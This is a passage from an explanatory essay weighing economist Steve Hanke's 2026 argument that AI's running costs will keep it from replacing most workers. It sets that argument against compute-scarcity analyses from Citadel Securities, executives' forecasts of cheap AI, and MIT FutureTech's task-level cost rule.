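# Steve Hanke's claim that AI costs too much to replace most jobs

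## What Steve Hanke said, and the terms needed to judge it

Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in the summer of 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) will not replace most workers because it often costs more than the people it would replace. He made the argument in an email interview with the news site Business Insider. Much of the public debate about AI and employment is about whether a model can draft a contract or write a computer program as well as an employee can. Hanke focuses instead on cost, arguing that even when a machine can do a job, an employer will keep the employee if running the machine costs more than the wage.

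Two outlets reported the interview on 3 August 2026. TechSpot published *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026), and the Chinese technology site IT Home wrote a report that appeared on the Phoenix news portal as 凤凰网's *经济学家汉克：AI成本极高，难以大规模取代人力* (2026). The Chinese title means roughly "Economist Hanke: AI is extremely costly and can hardly replace labour on a large scale". IT Home printed Hanke's answers in Chinese, so any English version of them has been translated back and may differ from what he typed.

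Both reports quote Hanke denying that companies will lay off everyone, but neither quotes him comparing the cost of AI with a wage. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "Businesses will not be firing everybody and replacing them with AI," then explains in its own words that replacing everybody would cost companies more than employing humans. IT Home follows its quotation with an explanation, also in its own words, that "in many cases" (在很多情况下) using AI costs more than hiring. TechSpot's paraphrase lacks that qualifier. Reporters drop qualifiers more often than they invent them, so IT Home's weaker wording is the safer guide to what Hanke meant.

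In his quoted remarks, Hanke is much firmer about whether AI will be free. He saw "a good dose of idiotic economic reasoning" in the belief that the most advanced AI will cost users nothing and suppliers almost nothing, a belief that TechSpot linked to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. But AI could still be cheaper than a person without being free. Like AI, a dishwasher needs water, power and physical capital, and it is still cheaper than paying somebody to wash up.

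### Three versions of the claim

TechSpot's headline went further than either paraphrase and attributed to Hanke the claim that AI "won't destroy most jobs" because it costs more than hiring humans. This makes three versions of his claim: AI will not replace everybody, AI costs more in many cases, and most jobs are safe because of AI's cost.

"Not everybody" is the easiest claim to defend. It is false only if companies replace every employee, which hardly anyone predicts. Even Musk, according to IT Home, expects AI to take over the great majority of jobs, but not all. Hanke's quoted sentence would still be true if a company dismissed nine in ten of its workers. To support it, one only needs an example of work that companies will keep paying people to do, for whatever reason.

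Anyone can check "in many cases" against current bills by comparing what it costs for a person and for AI to do the same work to the same standard. AI's cost must include its failed attempts and the human time spent checking its output. The claim would hold if AI were more expensive in a good number of these comparisons, even if it were cheaper in as many or more, because "many" doesn't specify a proportion.

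Someone defending the headline's claim about "most jobs" has to show much more. They need a count across the whole labour market. Because the headline is a forecast and a cost comparison describes the present, they also need a reason to think the comparison will hold in later years. And they have to show that cost is the reason jobs survive, since jobs can also survive because the law requires a licensed human or customers want one. Employers can also cut staff where AI is more expensive, if they misjudge the cost. TechSpot mentioned tens of thousands of recent layoffs that came directly or indirectly from AI, too few to settle anything about most jobs.

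An example from the economist Jason Furman, who formerly ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, illustrates how these versions differ. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of thirty-five did in his time. If he is right and a president acted on it, the council would lose about twenty-five posts. Hanke's quoted sentence would still be true, since ten people would remain, but TechSpot's headline would be false for that office. The example only illustrates the logic, because Furman estimated what AI can do without comparing costs, and he warned that his essay contained almost no data.

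### His other points and his earlier warnings

Hanke called AI "incredibly costly" and said that it needs "huge amounts of water, power, and physical capital". IT Home's version of the quotation gives graphics processing units, the specialised chips on which most AI models run, as an example of the capital. Its reporter put the planned capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at about $700 billion in 2026 and about $1 trillion in 2027. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. These figures are totals for the four companies and don't measure the cost of one piece of AI work.

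He also rejected the comparison of AI with ordinary software as "apples and oranges" and called some of the industry's visionaries "charlatans and hucksters". In IT Home's report, which quotes his reasoning on software at more length than TechSpot's, he said that developers can copy and sell a finished program without limit at almost no cost, whereas AI uses additional computing power and other resources every time it serves a user. TechSpot's paraphrase is slightly unclear on this point because it refers to extra costs "for customers", while the fuller quotation is about the supplier's costs.

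Finally, Hanke said that how far the AI revolution goes will depend on the "cost of scarce resources that are gobbled up by AI". In TechSpot's account, the same costs will also decide whether and when an AI bubble bursts. IT Home did not mention the bubble and contrasted resource costs with market enthusiasm.

Hanke had already been warning of a bubble. On 6 November 2025, in a conversation with the interviewer David Lin transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Markets Tank*, he said that his own indicator and two others put the stock market in bubble territory. He said investors were looking at technology shares and concluding that earnings would have to be "on another planet" to justify the prices. The following month, his newsletter, *The Hanke Bulletin*, reprinted answers he had given to Business Insider, in which he said that his indicator was at an all-time high and that nobody could know when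 the bubble would end or whether it would pop or slowly deflate. IT Home later reported that he had also warned that autumn that the AI boom could cool quickly if the big technology companies missed their growth targets, and had advised investors to fasten their seat belts. It also reported that in February 2026 he called AI overhyped and possibly dangerous.

Apart from the February remark, which IT Home reported without context, these warnings were about share prices. Hanke explained to Lin that his indicator compares the price of a dollar of income from shares with the price of a dollar of income from bonds. It does not measure what AI costs to run. A crash in AI shares might change what suppliers charge, but it would not show an employer whether a model is cheaper than a clerk.

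Hanke is professor of applied economics at Johns Hopkins, and his main fields are money, currencies and natural resources, especially water. His doctoral dissertation was about how water meters affect a town's demand for water. *An Interview with Steve H. Hanke on His Life and Work* (List, Schuler and Hofmann, 2025), a paper in a series he directs, credits him with an important role in new currency systems in Argentina, Estonia, Bulgaria and several other countries. His author page at the business magazine Fortune, *Steve H. Hanke*, gives his nickname as "the Money Doctor". In 1981–82 he worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which Furman likens to an in-house think tank for the president. List and colleagues record that he was a senior economist on its staff. IT Home wrongly called him a member of the council, a title held only by the three economists who lead it. He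 therefore has long experience of pricing scarce resources, but List and colleagues don't name labour markets or computing among his specialities.

### The cost terms

Hanke's contrast between AI and software depends on what a supplier must spend each time somebody uses the product. For AI, that spending goes largely on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. When somebody asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe, producing the reply is inference, and the developer has already completed the training.

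AI suppliers measure and bill usage in tokens, which are small chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A tenant who pastes in a ten-page lease and asks for a summary uses tokens for all ten pages and for the summary.

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A chatbot asked how to get from Leeds to Paris gives one answer. An agent told to book the trip has to search timetables, compare fares, fill in a form and check the confirmation. Each step requires more inference, and the model usually has to process much of the earlier material again, so an agent tends to use far more tokens than a chatbot giving a single answer. This matters for Hanke's claim because replacing an employee usually means handing over this kind of multi-step work.

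Economists separate fixed cost, which does not depend on how much is produced, from marginal cost, the extra cost of producing one more unit. A baker pays for the oven once but pays for flour with every loaf. For an AI developer, training is the large fixed cost and inference is the marginal cost. For a company that buys AI, the fixed cost is fitting it into the business. Writing in Fortune (2026), Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School considered this the biggest cost, because configuring the tools for an organisation and keeping them up to date takes time and energy.

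Whether AI costs more than a person can depend on how many tasks a company spreads that fixed cost over. Suppose that installation costs $100,000, that each completed task then costs $1, and that an employee would do the same task for $20. The AI would cost $101 per task over 1,000 tasks, about five times as much as the employee, but $1.10 per task over a million. The same system at the same rates could therefore cost a small firm more than its employees and a large firm less.

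The price of AI is what the customer pays for it, and the cost is what the supplier spends to provide it. The price can be higher or lower than the cost. A supermarket, for example, may sell milk for less than it paid the dairy in order to bring shoppers in. *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026), citing a summary by the writer Ed Zitron, notes that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, listed revenue (what users pay) separately from cost of revenue (what the service costs to provide) in its 2025 accounts. An employer choosing between AI and a new recruit compares the price of the AI with the recruit's pay, whereas Hanke's remarks about water, power and chips are about cost. AI can be very expensive to supply and still cheap to buy for as long as investors cover the difference, which is why his warnings about a bubble are relevant to his claim about jobs.

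The remaining distinction is between a task, which is one piece of work, and a job, which is the set of tasks one person is employed to do. AI is billed by the task or the token, while a salary covers the whole set, so a saving on one task does not show that the job will disappear. The usual example is the spreadsheet. VisiCalc, the first electronic one, went on sale in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), people predicted mass unemployment for bookkeepers, but the number of accountants quadrupled over the next forty years. The job of accountant therefore survived the loss of one of its tasks. However, the prediction was about bookkeepers and the count is of accountants, who do a wider range of work, so the figure does not show what happened to people whose jobs consisted mostly of calculations.

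## The case that AI costs too much to replace most workers

Hanke never set out his argument in order, but his quoted answers supply most of it, and the reporters' paraphrases supply the comparison with wages. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each use of AI consumes scarce resources, such as electricity, water and time on specialised chips.
2. The marginal cost of AI work therefore stays above zero, however many customers there are.
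3. For much of the work that people do, that cost is higher than the wage.
4. Firms choose the cheaper option.
5. So most workers keep their jobs.

AI clearly consumes scarce resources. TechSpot quotes Hanke calling it "very resource-intensive", and a commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that power and cooling costs continue after a company has built its systems. It is nearly as clear that the marginal cost of AI is above zero. A chip working on one customer's request cannot work on another's, so each request uses computing time the supplier could have sold. Even a supplier with idle chips has to pay for the electricity to answer one more question.

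Hanke gave the least support to premise 3, that AI often costs more than the wage, although his conclusion about jobs depends on it.

Economists usually assume that firms choose the cheaper option. Neil Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, applies this assumption to AI and argues that firms will hand over work when AI is cheaper than a person, whatever a demonstration suggests it can do. This is reasonable as a tendency, because a firm that replaces its staff with something more expensive loses money and eventually has to reverse the decision or fall behind its competitors. But the correction takes time, and the staff have already lost their jobs by then.

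Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion about most workers doesn't quite follow. "Much of the work" could be a third of it. Jobs also mix different tasks. Suppose ten clerks each spend half the day entering invoices, which AI does cheaply, and the other half phoning suppliers, which AI does at greater cost than a clerk. The employer could automate the invoices, give all the calls to five of the clerks, and cut the other five jobs, even though AI would still cost more than a person for half of the work.

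### What one more copy costs, and one more answer

Hanke argues for premise 2 by contrasting AI with software. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company spends $10 million writing a tax program. Sending each copy over the internet then costs a fraction of a cent, and buyers run the program on their own computers, using their own electricity. To break even, the company has to charge each customer $10,000 if 1,000 people buy the program, but only about a dollar if ten million do. The cost per customer keeps falling towards zero as sales grow.

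Now suppose the company spends the same $10 million training an AI model that answers tax questions. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and the supplier's chips have to run a calculation through a very large network of numbers for each token. They do this again for the next customer, even if the question is nearly the same. If an answer uses two cents' worth of chip time and electricity, a billion answers cost an average of three cents each, with one cent for training and two for inference. Better chips or a more efficient model could reduce the two cents, but more customers would not. With the tax program, adding customers was enough to keep lowering the average cost.

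This affects how each company can charge. The software company can offer a free version or a flat yearly fee because heavy users cost it no more than light users. An AI supplier that charges a flat fee can lose money on its heaviest users, which is a good reason to bill by the token. An AI supplier also can't charge less than its marginal cost for long unless investors or other products cover the loss.

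In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Benedict Evans says the price of a token falls somewhere between the seller's marginal cost and the buyer's return on the money. If an answer costs two cents to produce and saves a firm $5 of an accountant's time, any price from two cents to $5 could suit both sides, and competition among suppliers decides which. Hanke's contrast establishes that the marginal cost is above zero, but to show that the accountant is safe, he would have to show that it is above $5.

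The contrast also weakens where AI can write the software. A firm might pay an AI agent once to write a program that sorts its invoices, then run the program at almost no cost. The spending on AI is then a fixed cost, like the $10 million for the tax program. In Hanke's defence, this works only for tasks that follow fixed rules. A firm that wants AI to reply to angry customers has to run the model for every letter.

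### How automation could raise its own cost

A more developed version of the cost argument had already appeared in February 2026, in reply to an essay about mass layoffs. The essay, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is by CitriniResearch, a small firm that analyses the economy for investors. It is written as an imaginary memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. CitriniResearch calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend part of the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers buy less, so companies that sell to them cut costs by replacing more staff, in a loop with "no natural brake".

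One of the essay's examples shows how a company's AI bill can grow rapidly while it cuts jobs. The company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so its total spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. The scenario assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper, until the marginal cost of a coding agent is roughly the cost of the electricity. CitriniResearch could therefore accept Hanke's point that AI is never free, but its scenario rules out premise 3.

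Citadel Securities (2026) published the reply. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes it to Frank Flight, who writes the firm's notes on the world economy. Flight argued that the rising cost of compute would limit the loop. Replacing office workers on such a scale would take "orders of magnitude" more compute than firms use now, meaning at least a hundred times as much. As firms competed for chips, data centres and power, the marginal cost of compute would rise. Once it exceeded the marginal cost of human labour "for certain tasks", firms would stop replacing people in those tasks, a limit Flight called "a natural economic boundary".

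Hanke holds that AI already costs more than people in many cases, while Flight argues that automation itself would raise the cost of AI. Flight's reasoning could be sound even if AI were cheaper than every office worker today. One law firm that replaces its paralegals has no effect on the price of chips, but if every law firm, bank and insurer replaced office workers with AI, they would all pay more.

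Before the essay came out, Flight (2026) observed in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that each improvement in a model's ability was taking disproportionately more compute, so chips and power would increasingly limit progress. He added the condition "absent imminent breakthroughs", since a discovery that reduced the compute needed would loosen the limit.

If compute becomes more expensive, work returns to people first where employers save the least in wages for each unit of compute. Suppose an hour's worth of bookkeeping and an hour's worth of financial analysis each take $10 of compute, while a bookkeeper costs $25 an hour and an analyst costs $70. At first, AI is cheaper for both. If a rush to automate then quadruples the price of compute, AI costs $40 for each hour's worth of work, so bookkeeping goes back to people and the analysis stays with AI.

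Flight (2026) extended the argument in *Tokenomics*, a note from June, which argues that high prices ration scarce compute towards the uses that justify the expense. If a model can do an expensive professional's work with no more compute than a clerk's, the professional's work is one of those uses, which makes the argument less reassuring about well-paid office jobs. Harder work often takes more compute, however, and that would narrow the difference in value per unit of compute between the two jobs.

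The price of compute also can't rise so far that automation stops altogether. If firms gave all the work back to people, demand for compute would collapse and so would its price. The price settles where the last task that firms automate costs about the same whether AI or a person does it. Almost any machine, including the dishwasher and the combine harvester, has a similar boundary between the work it takes over and the work left to people. Flight's reasoning isn't enough to determine whether AI would reach its boundary after taking over a twentieth of office work or nine-tenths of it.

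### Why agents might be expensive

*The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, April 2026) added a reason to expect the boundary to come early. An agent's use of compute grows faster than the length of its task, because at each step the model has to reprocess a history that gets longer as it works.

Suppose each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens and the model reprocesses the entire history at every step. A 10-step task then takes 1,000 tokens for the first step, 2,000 for the second and so on, for a total of 55,000. A 100-step task takes 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. A task of *n* steps takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 thousand tokens, so doubling the number of steps in a long task roughly quadruples the cost.

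A person's pay rises only in proportion to the time a task takes, while the agent's cost rises faster. In an invented example, tokens cost $2 per million and a person is paid $1 per step. A 10-step task costs 11 cents with the agent and $10 with the person. A 100-step task costs about $10 with the agent and $100 with the person, and a 1,000-step task costs $1,001 and $1,000. The agent's cost advantage therefore disappears as tasks get longer. Since jobs contain many long tasks, Flight concluded that AI was more likely to assist workers than to replace them.

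The example is close to the worst case, because developers can store the results of earlier processing to make rereading cheaper, and can have the agent replace old material with a short summary. In his opening summary, Flight wrote that compute rises "quadratically" with the complexity of the task, as in the example, but in his explanation he made the weaker and more defensible claim that it rises "often more than proportionally". He accepted that newer models reason with fewer tokens than older ones, but expected the growing size of the tasks to outweigh the saving.

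He also warned that firms might be basing their plans on unrealistic estimates of what such systems cost to run. That counts against premise 4, because a firm that underestimates the cost may replace workers even where the workers are cheaper.

Citadel Securities is a market maker, a trading firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and other securities and earns money on the difference between the two prices. It writes these notes for professional investors, with a notice that they are not investment research, and Flight mainly uses them to discuss what markets have got wrong. His employer may gain or lose from the prices he discusses, which is a reason to check his figures and choice of evidence, but readers can judge his reasoning about compute prices without knowing who pays him.

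### Objections and replies

The simplest objection to Hanke is that AI, like the dishwasher, can cost a good deal and still be cheaper than a person. Data centres can use huge amounts of water, power and capital but have a low cost per task if they do an enormous number of tasks. Premises 1 and 2 therefore do not support premise 3.

Hanke's defenders could reply that he aimed his remarks about resources at people who expect AI to be free, and that the first two premises are enough to answer them. They could support premise 3 with separate evidence, such as company bills. In *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*, Rogelberg reports that an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia said AI currently costs more than employees. This reply shows that premise 3 may well be true for some work, but only comparisons of actual costs can show for how much.

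Even if the bills show that AI is more expensive than workers today, both costs may change. According to IT Home's report for 凤凰网, AI's supporters expect more energy-efficient hardware to reduce running costs, and TechSpot names Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, among those who expect costs to fall. Huang sells that hardware, so his optimism is no more disinterested than Citadel's doubts. Evans thinks nobody can forecast the long-run price of tokens, because supply, demand, the seller's marginal cost and the buyer's return are all unknown. If he is right, nobody can confidently predict whether AI will be cheap or expensive.

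Hanke's best defense is that he said the cost of scarce resources would decide how far AI goes, rather than simply projecting today's bill into the future. Flight described a way that cost could rise as AI spreads. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower price per task if agents use more tokens, and Flight (2026), in *Elastic Expectations*, calls the cost of completing a useful unit of work the relevant price. Employers have to decide at today's prices, so expensive AI protects workers for as long as it stays expensive, but that isn't enough assurance for a worker thirty years from retirement.

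Flight's argument is weakest on supply. Demand for compute rises by definition when firms automate more, but the marginal cost rises only if supply can't keep up. High prices reward anybody who builds chips, power stations and data centres. When the new capacity opens, the price falls, and firms can again afford to automate tasks they had left to people. Flight concedes in the February note that labour's share of income could collapse if firms could replace nearly everyone "at relatively stable cost". By June Citadel Securities thought that more efficient models and better infrastructure could offset some of the physical limits over the medium term. In August Flight reported that token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June while companies' spending on AI rose, so buyers were using more tokens.

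Employers who find the best models too expensive can switch to cheaper ones instead of going back to people, and in June Flight saw signs that many were doing so. The price of the most advanced AI therefore protects only workers whose tasks a cheaper model can't do well enough.

Flight's best reply is that supply could lag behind demand for a long time. He estimated that a typical data centre takes about eighteen months to build, and demand can keep growing in the meantime. He pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource grows when people use it more efficiently, as when nineteenth-century England burned more coal after its steam engines improved. If cheaper AI attracts enough extra use to fill each new data centre, compute could stay scarce for years. Chip rental prices gave him some support, since they had recovered from their June lows while token prices fell. But this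 kind of scarcity comes from people using more AI, and some of that extra use could be replacing workers, so persistently high chip prices would not show that workers were safe.

Both versions of the cost argument also treat wages as fixed. In CitriniResearch's scenario, a product manager earning $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that existing drivers' pay falls. Falling wages make people cheaper relative to AI, so employers would stop replacing them sooner. The limit on replacement would then hold partly because people had accepted less money. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky drew a parallel with the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Flight expects wages to rise, because a worker who produces more with AI is worth more to an employer.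 If he is wrong, most people could keep a job, as Hanke claims, and still be worse off.

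## The case that AI will become cheap enough to do most work

The people Hanke argues against make two forecasts about the cost of AI, sometimes in the same interview. The first is that AI and robots will make almost everything free, so that money stops mattering. The second, weaker forecast is that AI will cost less than people for most work. Hanke directed his quoted remarks at the idea of free AI, but employers would have a reason to cut staff even if AI were only cheaper than their workers.

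### Nearly free

Elon Musk takes this argument furthest. In a podcast of 6 January 2026, he said that AI and robots would make everything "free, basically", and advised people not to save for retirement because saving wouldn't matter in 10 or 20 years (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

He reasoned that prices depend on the amount of money relative to the supply of goods and services. Suppose the people of a small country spend $1,000 a year, all of it on 100 loaves of bread at $10 each. If robots bake 10,000 loaves and total spending stays the same, a loaf costs ten cents. But the loaf still has a price, and somebody without ten cents still goes hungry. For money to become irrelevant, people would have to run out of wants that robots can't easily satisfy. Musk expects that too. *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports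 that in June 2026 he predicted AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans". But some wants would still be hard to satisfy, because robots could build any number of houses but couldn't put all of them on the same beach.

Musk calls the result "universal high income". In January he expected it to come mainly from falling prices, and admitted that he hadn't worked out the details. By April he was describing it as a federal government payment to address "the unemployment caused by AI", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*. A government payment is useful only while money still matters, so it could at most be a temporary step toward the world he describes.

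Musk has also become vaguer about when that world will arrive. In November 2025 he predicted that work would be optional and money irrelevant in 10 to 20 years, or between 2035 and 2045 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*). In September 2026 he told a Chinese broadcaster only that it was "not clear to me that money will even matter in the future". Fore (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that Musk has made similar predictions for years and kept postponing them.

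In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. AI suppliers now also have to pay for chips and buildings, and for the people who make them. Altman imagines robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. As that equipment became cheaper, electricity would make up most of the remaining cost.

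Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries. An agent that works for hours uses far more, but the electricity could still cost much less than an employee's time. Altman called this "intelligence too cheap to meter", meaning so cheap that it would hardly be worth measuring each customer's use. According to Fortune (2025), he said the following month that the industry seemed about to deliver it.

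However, Altman expects compute to stay scarce. In an interview at Stanford University, he said that demand would probably grow faster than the supply of hardware for as long as AI keeps improving, according to 李 in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则* (roughly, "Altman: cheap tokens rewrite the rules for start-ups"). He compared AI to energy, which people would use more of if its price fell tenfold. If compute stays scarce, the price employers pay for AI could stay far above the cost of the electricity.

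### Cheaper than a person

Even if Hanke is right that AI will never be nearly free, it could still replace most workers. Suppose an insurer's staff settle a million claims a year at $30 each, and AI could settle them to the same standard for $12 each, including all checking and correction. The insurer would spend $12 million a year on AI and save $18 million. If scarce chips and power then doubled the cost of AI to $24 a claim, the insurer would still save $6 million a year.

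Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has long argued that gains in efficiency will make AI hardware and operations cheaper, according to TechSpot. Such gains would reduce the cost of each answer, but not to zero. Huang's claim is about costs rather than jobs, and TechSpot paraphrases it without a date or figure, so it is hard to test as a forecast or check for revisions.

The economist Anton Korinek makes the most far-reaching argument about jobs. He argues that if developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in every area, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution", and labour itself could become "optional for the economy". *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, quotes his argument.

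The comparison with the Industrial Revolution depends on how much work machines leave for people. A power loom produced more cloth than a hand weaver, but somebody still had to tend it, so a mill owner who wanted more cloth needed more looms and more workers. If AI could do all of the workers' tasks, an employer could increase output by buying more AI and hiring nobody. The economy could then run without human labour, but most people would still need a wage, and AI's price would limit what they could earn. If AI did an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $3, few employers would pay a bookkeeper more than that for the same work. Three dollars an hour is well above zero but too little to live on in a rich country.

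Korinek's argument depends on AGI. In September 2026 he told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that "from big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet". He also said that fully automating AI research could cause explosive economic growth in as little as three years.

### The forecasts about jobs and their revisions

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has warned since 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. By February 2026 he was suggesting that AI could become capable of most jobs, if not all, in "much less than five years" (Fortune, 2026). The later forecast covers far more jobs, but it is about AI's capability. An AI system could be capable of a job and still cost more than the person who does it, so Amodei's forecast could come true without refuting Hanke.

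It is unclear whether Amodei has changed his mind. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back AI jobs apocalypse predictions* (May 2026) reports that he now thinks automation may expand the work people do. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in the same week his co-founder Chris Olah warned of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale". The two statements are compatible, since automation could create more work for some people while others lose their jobs.

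Altman has more clearly revised his forecast about jobs. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, reported that in February 2026 Altman said AI would soon do a chief executive's job better than "certainly me". In May he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He had underestimated the "human part" of employment, according to Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*. By July he expected people in a world with superintelligence to be "much busier" than they had imagined, as Tangermann (2026) reported on the technology site Futurism. Altman did not withdraw his forecast about cost in these statements, so he now seems to expect both very cheap AI and plenty of work for people.

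Musk also sounded milder in the autumn than in January, when he said that AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs. At the White House on 29 September, he promised everyone better healthcare, and a reporter called out that people without a job wouldn't get it. Musk replied, "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," according to Stanciuc (2026) in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*.

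All four executives have money at stake. Huang sells the chips, and Altman and Amodei sell the models. Musk's Tesla pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of delivering a million humanoid robots. According to a commentary in Fortune, AI companies predict mass replacement because their costs are so high. Investors can justify spending far more on a product they believe will take over the world's office work than on another piece of office software. But a company preparing to sell shares to the public may prefer to sound less threatening, and according to the May article, Altman and Amodei softened their warnings as their companies considered doing so. Self-interest could therefore explain both the alarm and the reassurance. Korinek also has a potential conflict of interest, since he leads research on the economics of advanced AI at Anthropic.

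### Four premises

Tawil describes a group he calls "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. He gives their argument three premises and treats AI's lower price as one reason for employers to adopt it. Because Hanke disputes the price, it needs a premise of its own:

1. AI will become able to do most of the tasks in most jobs.
2. The cost of each task will keep falling until AI is cheaper than a person.
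3. Employers will adopt AI quickly.
4. Few tasks, whether old or new, will remain reserved for people.

Tawil cites GDPval as evidence that AI's capabilities are growing. OpenAI built the test from 1,320 work tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took about seven hours each. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, on 220 of the tasks and found it equal to or better than a human's work 83% of the time.

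Sceptics reply that a job is harder than a set of well-defined tasks. They cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that would take a person several days. In March 2026 the best agent matched or beat the human standard on only 4.17% of them. Models also don't learn from daily feedback as a new employee does. Those who are alarmed expect capabilities to keep growing, perhaps faster once AI automates research on AI itself. A score from March 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to later models.

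Both tests cover computer work. Replacing cooks, nurses and builders would also require cheap, reliable robots, and Tesla's humanoid robot has had several production delays. People who are alarmed about AI could therefore be right about office work even if AI doesn't take most jobs.

Those who expect costs to fall point to better chips, more efficient models and, in Altman's version, automated construction. Tawil adds that AI can work around the clock and that employers pay no payroll tax or health insurance for it. Apart from the scarcity of compute, which even Altman expects to last, the main obstacle is the need to check AI's work. Tawil notes that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may have to check everything it does because nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

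The need to check AI's work sets a minimum for the cost per accepted result, which is everything an employer spends to get one usable piece of work. Suppose an analyst paid $60 an hour takes an hour to write a report. If AI drafts it for $1 and the analyst checks it in 20 minutes, the accepted report costs $21. If the AI were free, the report would still cost $20. But each report now takes an analyst a third as long, so ten analysts could produce as many as thirty did before. Checking protects the jobs only if it takes nearly as long as doing the work, which Tawil says is often the case.

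Musk argues that competition will push companies to adopt AI rapidly. In the January podcast, he said that skyscrapers were once full of people doing calculations by hand, until a single laptop with a spreadsheet could outperform them. He argued that a spreadsheet with even a few cells calculated by hand couldn't compete with a fully automatic one, and that in the same way "companies that are entirely AI will demolish companies that are not". He conceded that there was "a lot of inertia", since a company can keep people in jobs that AI could do until a rival forces it to change.

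That inertia could last a long time. Factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their factories around electric power, Tawil writes, and today's companies have data scattered across incompatible systems and unresolved questions about who is liable for AI's mistakes. TechSpot reports that some early movers, including Ford and Klarna, have rehired workers after the systems that replaced them performed worse. The alarmed can reply that a new company has no old systems to replace. Tawil cites an experiment in which start-ups randomly chosen for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. That shows an advantage for companies whose people use AI well, but Musk's claim is much stronger because it is about companies with no people. His comparison also fails for jobs where customers are paying partly for a human or the law requires one, such as therapist or judge.

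The premise that few tasks will remain for people is the hardest to test, because it covers jobs that don't exist yet. Tawil illustrates the worry with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one supervisor. The checkouts are cheaper to run, but that doesn't lead customers to buy more groceries, so the shop has no reason to rehire the other three cashiers.

The economist Alex Imas objects that people will pay for work other than the cashiers'. Around 1900, 40% of American workers farmed, compared with under 2% today (Fortune, 2026). As food became cheap, people spent their money on other things, and workers moved into factories and then services. Imas expects a similar shift with AI, where what is scarce will be the work people value because a human does it. Altman similarly wrote in his 2025 essay that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and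 don't care much about machines.

People alarmed about AI reply that former farm workers had decades to move, and that they moved into jobs machines couldn't yet do. If AI keeps improving, it could take over many of the new jobs too. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Tawil quotes, fears there "might not be enough demand to provide employment for everyone who wants it". Musk expects robots to look after children, teach and care for elderly parents, which includes much of the work Imas expects to remain human. Cost alone wouldn't settle that disagreement, because some parents would pay more for a human nanny even if a robot were safe and nearly free.

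## The case that cost decides task by task

FutureTech, Neil Thompson's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes a position between Hanke's and his opponents'. The group agrees with Hanke that AI costs money and that firms choose the cheaper option, but it thinks that whether AI is cheaper depends on the task, how reliably AI does it, and how much of that work the firm has.

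Their rule is that a firm will automate a task when the full cost of doing it with AI is lower than what the firm pays people to do it. The full cost covers installing the system, running it, checking its output and correcting its mistakes. The rule can be used to test Hanke's comparison of AI's cost with wages one task at a time.

### What computer vision cost

The group first applied the rule to computer vision, software that interprets images, for instance to spot a cracked part on an assembly line. Earlier researchers had mostly measured AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do, regardless of cost. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *Beyond AI Exposure* which of those tasks a firm would pay to automate.

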